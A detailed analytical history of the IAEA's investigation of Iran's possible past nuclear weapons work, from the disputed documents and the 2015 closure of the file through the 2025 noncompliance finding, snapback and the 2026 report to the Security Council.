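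### Where the documents came from

Many of the details came from over a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, supplied by a member state that the Agency did not name. The Agency learned of the material in 2005. In May 2008 Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, which confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". Iran argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files, and dismissed the material on the firing system as "an animation game". Yet at a meeting that month Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme, so the dispute over the warhead studies was about whether the documents were authentic.

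The Agency thought the collection was too large and too complex to be a likely forgery. That is not conclusive, since an intelligence service could slip false pages in among real ones. The corroboration from other sources was more persuasive. More than ten states had provided information such as procurement, travel and financial records. The Agency also met a foreign expert who, according to one member state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds. A member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran's centrifuge technology said the network had also given Iran bomb design information.

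Amano judged the information "overall, credible". Outsiders could not tell how independent the governments' contributions were, because intelligence services share material with each other. The news agency IPS (2011) considered the evidence substantial for the years before 2003 but shaky on how much work continued afterward, and the IAEA admitted it knew less about the later period.

### The road map of July 2015

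The Agency and Iran held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without result. In November 2013 they agreed on a new framework, which led to 18 practical steps. Only three dealt with the weapons questions, and Iran had completed one of them by July 2015.

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six powers (the E3, the United States, Russia and China) agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a "road map" for resolving the weapons questions by the end of the year. Iran had to give the Agency written explanations by 15 August. The Agency would then send questions, experts would meet in Tehran, and both sides would finish this work by 15 October. Amano would give the Board his final assessment by 15 December.

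The road map had a deadline for almost every step but no standard for judging Iran's answers. Iran could carry it out in full by handing over papers and attending meetings, even if the Agency did not believe what Iran said. The United States had already indicated that it did not need a confession. In June Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States was "not fixated on Iran specifically accounting for what they did", and claimed "absolute knowledge" of certain military activities, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin*.

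### The samples from Parchin

Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but not the building they later suspected of housing the explosives chamber. After the Agency asked to see it in February 2012, satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building.

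In August 2015 the Associated Press published what it said was a draft of the confidential arrangement for the site. Under the draft, Iran would itself provide photographs, videos and seven samples from inside one building, plus more samples from two points outside the complex. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectorate, objected that inspectors had to be physically present when anyone took samples. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano replied in a statement that he was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had handed inspections over to Iran, and that the arrangements were "technically sound".

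A Carnegie Endowment article described negotiated procedures as "entirely usual" at a military base. Tariq Rauf, a director at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, argued that using Iranian technicians to collect samples would not necessarily spoil the results, and noted that inspectors' own clothes can contaminate a sample. But he assumed that inspectors would supervise the technicians directly. Western diplomats told Reuters that inspectors would be present.

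Iran announced on 21 September 2015 that it had taken samples at Parchin without inspectors present (*Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*, The Jordan Times). *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) reports that the Agency had followed the work through video, still cameras and GPS tracking. Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken the swipe samples but vouched for them (*IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, 2015). The nearest precedent that the Wisconsin Project discussed was in South Africa, where officials filmed the destruction of nuclear test shafts for the Agency in 1993, though inspectors visited that site before and after.

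Amano entered the building on 20 September and found it empty and recently renovated. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratory found no trace of them. It found two particles of what seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported the claim that a large cylinder had stood at the site in 2000.

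The samples thus did not support Iran's own account, so Iranian technicians probably had not doctored them to fit it. But the absence of chemicals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the renovation could have removed those traces too. Amano concluded that Iran's activities since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. Those activities probably harmed verification more than the sampling arrangement did, since even unhindered inspectors would have been taking swabs from a rebuilt room.

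### What Amano concluded

Amano sent the Board the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) on 2 December. He went through the 12 areas of the 2011 annex, with very uneven results:

| Subject | Iran's account | Amano's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | There was no coordinated weapons programme and no AMAD Plan | A structure suitable for coordinating such work existed before the end of 2003 |
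| Fast detonators | It wanted to prevent accidents with explosives, and later to supply the oil and gas industry | Relevant to a bomb, though other uses were growing |
| Multipoint initiation | It was for conventional weapons, and Iran never tried it in a hemisphere | Relevant to a bomb and to a few other uses |
| Parchin building | It stored chemicals | The evidence did not support this |
| Computer models of a bomb | Iran never made any | Iran made them before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but they were incomplete |
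| Neutron source | Iran did no work on the suspected type | No conclusion; one indicator was weaker than the Agency had thought |
| Missile warhead | It showed inspectors two workshops named in the documents | The workshops matched the documents; nothing else was new |
| Nuclear test and firing system | It had dismissed the firing-system material in 2008 | Nothing new since 2011 |

Some of Iran's explanations were poor. In 2014 it gave the Agency a list of five accidents to show why it needed safer detonators, but the Agency found that their dates did not fit and that they were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more accidents, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. It also refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling because the work had conventional military uses.

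Amano judged overall that Iran had pursued "a coordinated effort" relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards without coordination. He had "no credible indications" of any after 2009, though in 2011 he had written that some might still be going on. None of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

He also found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work, but the nuclear material accounts could not show whether a few kilograms had gone to the AMAD Plan. Member states had told the Agency that the plan had kilograms of uranium metal available, though it did not use them. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kilograms less material at one laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared. The Agency later decided that this discrepancy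 was within its margin of error, as any material available to the AMAD Plan would also have been.

### What the Board closed

The six powers submitted a draft resolution on 7 December, according to Press TV's *IAEA passes P5+1 draft resolution, closes Iran 'PMD' case* (2015), and the Board adopted it by consensus on 15 December. In the resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (IAEA, 2015), the Board "notes" Amano's assessment without endorsing or disputing it. It also notes that Iran and the Agency had completed the road map "in accordance with the agreed schedule" and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The only reason it gave for closing the file was that the two sides had kept to the timetable, and it did not say that Iran's answers were true or complete.

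The Board also decided to terminate its 12 earlier resolutions on Iran, including the 2005 noncompliance finding and the 2006 report to the Security Council. The termination would take effect once Amano verified that Iran had taken the first nuclear steps the JCPOA required, which he did in January 2016. Zarif, by then Iran's foreign minister, said the Board had "officially nullified" the resolutions, according to Radio Zamaneh's *IAEA closes file on Iran, clears nuclear program of suspicion*. The Board ended the resolutions' demands but did not declare that the 2005 finding had been wrong.

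President Hassan Rouhani claimed that the Agency and the Board had "admitted" that Iran never left its peaceful path, as quoted in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work* (2015). Amano had reported nearly the opposite. Ali Larijani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, was more accurate when he said the IAEA now held that Iran "did some research" on nuclear weapons. He called such research the right of every member.

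Iran's safeguards duties remained after the file was closed. The Board affirmed that the Agency could still verify them, and told Amano to report any new concern to the Board and the Security Council. Iran had also promised to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The Board added that the special inspections under the JCPOA set no precedent for other states. Russia had insisted on this condition in the negotiations, according to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015).

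### Was closing the file the price of the nuclear deal?

The American delegate, Henry Ensher, told the Board that the six powers had submitted the resolution "as called for in the JCPOA". They had therefore agreed in July, before Iran had answered any questions under the road map, to seek an end to the investigation. Murphy and Nasralla (2015) report in *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows Iran's programme, said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file. The Board had called such cooperation "essential and urgent" in 2012. Without a deal, the same governments would probably not have dropped the matter just after Amano had reported that Iran's work at Parchin had obstructed his inspectors.

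Supporters of the decision could reply that the Board had an answer to its main question. Iran had not confessed, but Amano had concluded in a published report that it had made a coordinated weapons-related effort. Kerry said this was consistent with what the United States had long believed. More questioning would probably have yielded little, while the JCPOA gave inspectors much better access. Ensher stressed that the Agency could still pursue new evidence, and it did so after Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

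This is a good defence of the bargain, but it does not show that the file was complete. Amano had not established where the equipment and records had gone or how much of the expertise Iran had kept. Both would affect how quickly Iran could build a bomb. Kerry's "absolute knowledge" could not settle these questions for other Board members, who had no way to check it.

The deal therefore determined when the Board closed the file, and probably whether it closed the file at all. There is no comparable sign that the deal softened the assessment, in which Amano contradicted Iran on the Parchin building and the computer models. Nor is it clear that the Board had grounds for a new noncompliance finding, since the Agency had not shown that the weapons studies involved undeclared nuclear material. But the unanswered questions were a reason to keep investigating, and the Board stopped because its leading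 members wanted the deal to go ahead.

In this case politics helped the accused state. Iran got easier terms than North Korea had in 1994, because it did not have to account further for its past unless new evidence emerged. The E3, which had pressed for the 2005 finding, co-sponsored the resolution that closed the weapons file in 2015, because Iran had agreed to limit its programme.

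## Iran, 2018 to June 2025: from uranium traces to a second noncompliance finding

When the Board closed Iran's weapons file in 2015, it left the Agency free to pursue new evidence. Much new evidence emerged in 2018, when Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents out of Iran. On 30 April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly presented some of it, including an Iranian diagram of a bomb with a uranium core and a neutron source. FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, later reproduced the diagram (FDD 2019).

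Outsiders could check only what Israel chose to release. For example, it published five of the ten or more slides in a presentation on neutron measurements, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Neutron Source*. The institute also writes that Iran had expected to build five bombs by March 2004 but scaled the programme down from autumn 2003, which fits Amano's 2015 assessment. The archive was most useful to the inspectors as a guide to places where Iran might have used undeclared nuclear material.

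### The four locations

In 2019 the Agency began asking Iran about possible undeclared material at four locations. That February inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran where satellite images had shown people scraping the ground since early November 2018. They reached Varamin and Marivan only in August 2020, after Iran argued that the Agency's requests had no legal basis. They did not go back to Lavisan-Shian, which they had visited in 2004, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

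Director General Grossi set out the Agency's view of each site in a February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). Iran replied in June with its own account, which the Agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025).

| Location | What the Agency thinks Iran did there | Iran's account |
|---|---|---|
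| Lavisan-Shian | Drilled flakes from a disc of natural uranium metal and processed them chemically, at least twice | The city took the land for a road, and the Agency closed the matter in 2004 |
| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003 that milled uranium ore, turned it into oxide and made uranium hexafluoride on a laboratory scale | A plant extracted sodium sulphate there until 2004, when it proved uneconomic |
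| Marivan | Carried out explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors | Workers disposed of faulty munitions at a disused mine |
| Turquzabad | Stored containers that had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both | Businesses used it to store goods such as detergents, tyres and scrap |

### What uranium particles can prove

Natural uranium in rock and soil is found in minerals. The Agency calls a uranium particle "anthropogenic" when people must have made it, for instance by turning ore into oxide. Such particles are hard to remove completely, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single one. The share of uranium-235 shows whether the uranium is natural, enriched or depleted, and depleted uranium is usually left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms in reactors, so its presence suggests some of the uranium has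 been in one.

At Varamin the particles were consistent with uranium conversion. At Turquzabad inspectors found processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236. Iran International puts the highest enrichment at 19 per cent, while Iran's reply gives 18. The Agency thinks that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. But the work at Varamin cannot explain the enriched and depleted particles, and the Agency has no assessment of their source.

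The particles do not show how much uranium there was, since a leaking cylinder and a dirty pipe can leave similar traces, so the Agency could not tell whether the containers had held nuclear material or only equipment. Particles can also travel on machinery and clothing, as Egypt suggested had happened at Inshas. Inspectors therefore need the state's explanation as well as the samples. At Marivan, for example, they found depleted uranium particles, but the Agency stopped pursuing the matter after Iran offered a possible explanation in spring 2023. The Agency did not change its view of the explosive experiments there.

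### Why the Agency rejected Iran's answers

The Agency repeatedly complained that Iran had not given "technically credible" explanations for the other two sites. It rejected Iran's sodium sulphate explanation for Varamin because inspectors found no trace of the chemical there. Iran replied that this did not prove the chemical had never been present, which is true after so many years. But even if inspectors had found sodium sulphate, it would not have explained the processed uranium.

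Iran and the Agency disagreed about what had happened to the containers at Turquzabad. Iran told the Agency in August 2023 that workers had dismantled all of them on site, but the Agency thought that some had been moved intact to an unknown location in 2018. Iran promised to give details of what had happened to the dismantled containers but had not done so by February 2025. It also said that a tenant had made minor changes to the ground before returning the site to the landlord.

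By May 2025 Iran's main explanation for the particles was sabotage. Iran said its security services had found "further clues" and that documents might follow "in due course". Without those documents, inspectors had little they could test. Iran does have enemies who sabotage its nuclear programme, and someone could in principle scatter uranium dust in a scrapyard, but this saboteur would have needed several kinds of uranium and access to two sites. The Agency also reported that some of the particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as uranium from an Iranian laboratory.

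Uranium from that laboratory, Jaber Ibn Hayan in Tehran, raised a separate problem that did not depend on particles. Iran had made uranium metal there in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. Inspectors measured a shortfall in 2011, which the Agency later attributed to measurement error. In March 2022 Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste at its Esfahan conversion plant and declared 302.7 kilograms of uranium, but the Agency's measurements did not match that figure.

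Iran corrected the Esfahan accounts in February 2024. The accounts then balanced, but the correction implied that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared 20 years earlier, so some of the uranium from the experiments was missing. The Agency told Iran in May that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran called the results "not correct" and pointed out that the material had been under Agency seal since 2003. Iran's original figure could still have been wrong, because the seals show only that nobody removed uranium after that date.

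### Five resolutions, 2020 to 2024

The Board adopted five resolutions on these questions before it found Iran in noncompliance.

In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully and satisfy the Agency's requests without further delay. Iran let inspectors into Varamin and Marivan that August, so the resolution may have helped.

In June 2022 the Board expressed "profound concern" that the questions remained open because of "insufficient substantive cooperation" by Iran. In November the Board decided it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the uranium particles, say where the material or equipment was now, and give the Agency the information and access it needed. The Board had used the same phrase about North Korea in 1993, and the wording gave Iran's failure to act more legal weight. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the November resolution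 passed by 26 votes to two, with five abstentions and two members absent.

In June 2024 the Board widened its demands, telling Iran to readmit experienced inspectors it had barred and to apply modified Code 3.1, which requires early reporting of new plants. Iran had accepted that rule in 2003 but said in 2024 that it had suspended it. The Board also warned that it might need a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared material. Only 20 members voted in favour this time, Russia and China voted against, and 12 abstained. In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for the assessment by spring 2025.

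### The comprehensive report of May 2025

On 31 May, Grossi delivered the assessment, which he based on all the safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency. His main conclusion, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), was that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. He also concluded that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes Grossi as calling Iran's cooperation "less than satisfactory" in "a number of respects".

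*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes several findings that go beyond Amano's in 2015. Amano had reached no conclusion on whether Iran made neutron sources, but the Agency now believed that Iran had made them at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and tested them in scaled-down implosion systems. It thought the uranium in them came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal produced at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. It also assessed that four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 had used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, although Iran had told Amano that it never tried its multipoint system in a hemisphere. Iran had apparently planned a further test there with uranium in the core, but the Agency did not know whether this test took place.

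Grossi did not accuse Iran of running a secret weapons programme in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* quotes his finding that there were "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme, and notes that American intelligence agreed. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi also said he could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. These statements are compatible because the Agency had found no sign of current secret work but could not vouch for the completeness of Iran's declarations without knowing where the old material was.

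Grossi was also concerned about Iran's declared uranium. According to The Express Tribune's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, by 17 May Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. This was 133.8 kilograms more than in February. Iran replied that the NPT sets no limit on enrichment and that inspectors monitored the stock. Grossi accepted that enrichment under safeguards was not in itself forbidden.

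Iran complained that Grossi had spent nine pages of his 22-page report on four locations when only two were still outstanding. Albright and colleagues complained that he had neglected about 15 other major sites described in the archive. They say the Agency has the full archive.

### The text of 12 June 2025

On 12 June the Board adopted resolution GOV/2025/38, which France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted. The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations* reports that 19 members voted in favour. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 members abstained, according to an AFP report on Space War. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid enough of their contributions. Unlike the finding on Syria, this resolution would still have passed, by 19 votes to 14, if every abstainer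 had voted against it.

The Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. The breach it identified was therefore Iran's conduct during the investigation. The text, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), covers the experiments and the secret plant of the early 2000s only in the preamble.

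North Korea had announced in 1993 that it was refusing access, whereas Iran had let inspectors into three of the sites and answered many of their questions. The Board therefore had to judge whether Iran's answers were good enough, which is more open to dispute than whether a state has refused access, and it relied on the Agency's technical opinion.

The finding leaves out two of the sponsors' complaints, about Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1 and about its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Grossi considered the code legally binding because Iran's safeguards agreement allows such arrangements to be changed only if both sides agree. Iran called it a voluntary measure that it was free to drop after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Iran's refusal was public and would have been the easiest breach to prove, but the Board only "underscores" the duty in a separate paragraph.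 The 60 per cent uranium appears only in the preamble, where the Board notes Grossi's concern.

The Board then used its two other legal grounds. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which matches paragraph 19 of the standard text, it found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, it found that Grossi's inability to give assurance raised questions for the Security Council. The Board had combined Article XII.C with paragraph 19 against North Korea, and with Article III.B.4 against Iran in 2005. Using all three made the finding harder to overturn with a single legal argument, because neither Article 19 nor Article III.B.4 requires a proven breach.

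But the Board did not send the case to the UN Security Council. It said it "will address the timing and content" of the report later, almost the same words it had used in September 2005. It described the report as "required" under Article XII.C but only "provided for" under Article 19. This difference fits Findlay's view that paragraph 19 leaves the Board a choice. Kitsell, introducing the text for the four sponsors, called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate. After the vote, Kitsell spoke of "when", not whether, the Board would report the matter.

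Iran could still have avoided the report, or at least softened it, by explaining the particles, locating the missing material and letting inspectors check. The Secretariat could then declare the issues settled, which would "remove the need" for the Board to consider them. Grossi would also have to be able to vouch for Iran's declarations. The Board did not ask Iran to admit that it had tried to build a bomb.

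### Old uranium and a closed file

Iran's first objection was that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015. But the Board had allowed for new concerns, and the uranium particles from Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan were new. The Arms Control Association, which wanted the Board to hold back for diplomatic reasons, still found Iran's argument unconvincing. The Association argued that the Agency was trying to account for nuclear material, and that Iran was not excused from helping because the work was connected to a closed investigation.

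The argument is stronger for Lavisan-Shian. In January 2022 the Agency told Iran that this issue was "no longer outstanding", and Iran could reasonably have thought it was finished. The Agency meant that more questions would probably produce nothing useful, because Iran had supplied so little information and had levelled the site. It never withdrew its conclusion that Iran had used undeclared uranium there. The phrase was badly chosen, but accepting Iran's reading would reward a state for destroying evidence.

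Iran also stressed how closely the Agency watched it. It received 493 of the 682 inspections conducted in 2024 in the 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force, and the Agency had concluded that its declared material remained in peaceful use. Both are signs of cooperation on declared material, but the noncompliance finding concerned material that Iran had not declared.

The sponsors' main reply was that the duty to account for nuclear material does not expire. The uranium Iran used two decades ago still existed, and Grossi could not rule out that some of it remained in Iran outside safeguards. This is a sound reading of the safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material and sets no time limit.

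The missing ten kilograms of natural uranium contained about 70 grams of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. Under Carlson's stricter definition, this amount alone might not count as noncompliance. The unexplained enriched particles at Turquzabad make the breach look more serious, because they suggest that Iran had stored something besides leftovers from the known experiments. Even so, governments in June 2025 were most worried about Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was not itself a safeguards violation.

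### Evidence from Israel

Iran said that the Agency's assessments came "entirely" from fabricated documents supplied by Israel. It also accused Israel, which has not joined the NPT, of murdering Iranian scientists. Israel had an interest in the outcome, and its government had decided which parts of the archive the public could see.

But inspectors took the samples themselves. The Agency bought some of the satellite images commercially, and it found the gap in the laboratory's accounts by comparing its own measurements with Iran's figures. None of this evidence depended on trusting Israel. The samples also provided a check on the leads, since inspectors would not have expected to find processed uranium at three of the sites if Israel had invented them. Iran could reject both the documents and the samples only by arguing that an enemy had forged the documents and planted the uranium particles.

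The weapons-related conclusions are more vulnerable to this objection. Iran said the case about neutron detectors at Marivan rested on photographs whose authenticity it disputed, and complained that the Agency had not shown it evidence for the neutron sources before publishing. Iran should have had a chance to answer those claims first. But the Board's finding does not depend on them, because Iran would have had to explain the uranium even if it had never worked on a weapon.

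### The October deadline

Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, allowed the remaining parties to restore earlier UN sanctions on Iran without a veto. This procedure, called snapback, was due to expire in October 2025. Critics could therefore suspect that the sponsors of the noncompliance resolution wanted a finding in time to use snapback.

The record supports the suspicion. When the Board voted in June 2024, the American ambassador, Laura Holgate, called October 2025 a "natural inflection point" and said that governments would benefit from a comprehensive report as it approached. Five months later the Board set a deadline for that report that fell well before October. Albright and colleagues urged the E3 to trigger snapback whether or not the Board sent the case to the Security Council. Snapback did not legally require a noncompliance finding, which limits the objection,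 but a finding would make snapback easier to defend politically.

The evidence would have supported an earlier finding. By November 2022 inspectors had the uranium particles and the Board had made its "essential and urgent" demand, but it waited nearly 31 more months to declare Iran in noncompliance. As in 2005, the timing probably depended on the sponsors' diplomatic calendar, and the delay gave Iran more time to answer. The charge that the finding was political would be stronger if the Board had ruled before Iran could reply, or if the evidence had contradicted it.

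The talks between Iran and the United States were a better reason to wait. Oman had mediated several rounds, which aimed to trade limits on Iran's nuclear programme for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had broken its obligations but warned that a censure could wreck the negotiations and raise the risk of conflict. Kitsell answered that the resolution would "only strengthen" diplomacy, and that Iran's legal duties could not depend on separate political considerations. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, so nobody can know how the resolution alone would have affected the talks.

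## Iran, June 2025 to late 2026: war, snapback and the report to the Security Council

When the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, the sponsors of the finding delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council and called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. Grossi described what followed in an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The Agency stopped its verification work when the bombing started, and at the end of June it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

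### How the old sanctions came back

The E3 triggered snapback in August 2025. Under resolution 2231, a party to the 2015 nuclear deal could complain to the Security Council that another party was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The British delegate later told the Council that the process was complete on 28 September 2025 and that six resolutions were back in force, according to a UN transcript. Those resolutions again required Iran to suspend enrichment, as the Council had first ordered in 2006.

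The E3 based snapback on Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal, not on the Board's finding.

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. Iran argues that the E3 had no standing to trigger snapback. Iran also says, as do Russia and China, that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's business with Iran ended then. According to another UN transcript, Russia adds that the committee overseeing the sanctions "ceased to exist in 2015".

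Whether resolution 2231 expired in October depends on whether the E3 had standing to complain. The resolution provided that its October termination would not take place if the old sanctions had already returned. If the E3's complaint was valid, the sanctions returned three weeks before the deadline and the termination did not take place. The E3 had a fairly strong claim to standing because they had stayed in the deal, unlike the United States, which left in 2018. But no court has ruled on the question, and each government decides for itself whether to apply the sanctions.

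Snapback also damaged an attempt to restore inspections. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Araghchi said the agreement would lapse if the sanctions returned, according to JNS's *IAEA Iran blocking access to nuclear sites hit by US Israeli strikes*. Inspectors had nonetheless visited many of the undamaged sites by November, Grossi told the Board. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted its next resolution.

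In February 2026 Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. The Agency suspended its work in Iran once more. Satellite images showed hits on several nuclear sites, and a strike on 29 March badly damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab.

### Was the finding a pretext for the attack?

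On 9 September 2026 China, Iran and Russia told the Board in a joint statement that the June 2025 finding was "politically motivated and far-fetched" and had "paved the way for attacks" on Iran. Iran's mission in Vienna published the text as *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026).

If they mean that the vote led Israel to attack, the planning dates are evidence against that. Netanyahu said on the day the bombing began that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and had first set it for the end of April 2025, before both the vote and Grossi's comprehensive report. He had reasons to present the operation as long planned, but an air force could not have prepared a campaign of that size overnight.

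Israel's choice of day is harder to explain. The date of the Board's meeting was known in advance, and Israel may have waited for the vote in the hope that a finding would soften criticism. But Trump's deadline for a deal also fell that week. He said on 13 June that he had given Iran 60 days and that this was day 61. Neither his statement nor Netanyahu's shows whether the vote affected the timing.

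A more serious accusation would be that the sponsors obtained the finding to prepare for war. France, Germany and the United Kingdom showed little sign of this, since they put off the report to leave room for talks. The accusation is harder to dismiss for the United States, which co-sponsored the finding and bombed Iran ten days later.

The finding was also a poor legal justification for force, though Israel or the United States could still cite it publicly. It concerned traces of uranium from work done about 20 years earlier, and Grossi had just reported no credible sign of a current secret programme. Only the Security Council can authorise force over such a breach, and the Board had not reported the case to it, so the vote gave neither country a right to attack.

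According to the joint statement, Grossi "explicitly" recognises in his own reports that the finding was the root cause of the trouble. In his November 2026 report, Grossi connects the interruption of inspections with the attacks. He mentions the finding just before the attacks but does not say that it led to them. The charge is even weaker for the second war, which began more than eight months after the finding.

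### Why the report took fifteen months

The Board adopted three more resolutions before the end of 2026, and only in the last did it report Iran to the Security Council.

| Date | For, against, abstaining | Main decision | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found Iran in noncompliance | Put off |
| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Asked Grossi to report before every quarterly meeting on Iran's safeguards and the restored UN resolutions | Put off |
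| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance and told it to account for its declared material | Put off, with a warning that the Board was ready to act |
| 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Repeated the call for an urgent remedy | Made |

Russia, China and Niger voted against the September 2026 resolution, and one state could not vote because it was behind on its contributions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The resolution would still have passed, by 23 votes to 11, if every abstainer had opposed it. The Board had the same members in November 2025 as in September 2026, and the number of votes against did not change, so the four extra votes in favour probably came from states that had abstained in November. Iran had kept inspectors away from most of its programme over those ten months, and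 those states may have lost patience.

Wells Griffith, the American ambassador, introduced the September resolution for the four sponsors. He called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute and listed the times the Board had postponed it: June, September and November 2025, then March and June 2026. Each time, he said, the Board had given Iran more time to cooperate, and cooperation had not improved. In the latest three months Iran had given the Agency no access to any nuclear facility.

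This account of the delay is reasonable, but it leaves out two things. The E3 had already brought back the UN sanctions through snapback, so the sponsors needed a report much less than in 2006, when it was their only way to get sanctions. The later delays also coincided with negotiations. On 17 June 2026, a week after the Board had again held back from reporting Iran, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, with the Agency supervising. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council at its next regular meeting.

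The sponsors had a stronger case when they said the Board had to report Iran than when they implied that this duty had dictated the timing. The delay was lawful, but the sponsors used the report as a threat while they thought it might produce concessions, and called it a procedural necessity once they no longer thought so. The Board had used the threat in much the same way between 2003 and 2006.

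### The claim that the report "lacks a legal basis"

The joint statement by China, Iran and Russia applies the phrase "lacks a legal basis" first to the reports that Grossi now has to write on the restored Security Council resolutions, and in a later paragraph to the "alleged 'referral'" itself. An October 2026 article by the Arms Control Association quotes the first passage as if it were about the referral, which makes the three governments' legal argument look more developed than it was.

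The objection to Grossi's reports follows from their position on snapback. If the old resolutions never returned, the Board had no reason to ask him how Iran was implementing them. But this argument doesn't apply to the noncompliance report. The Board's duty to make that report comes from Article XII.C of the Statute, which has been in force since 1957, and it holds whether or not Resolution 2231 has expired.

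To successfully challenge the report on legal grounds, Iran therefore has to refute the finding. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, tried to do so on Iranian state television, saying that Iran had not been in noncompliance and so the Board had no grounds for a referral, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). He argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks.

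That cannot be true of the original finding, which the Board made in June 2025, the day before the attacks, and based on Iran's conduct since 2019. The Board restated the finding a year later. The Arms Control Association's article could also mislead readers on this point, since it dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

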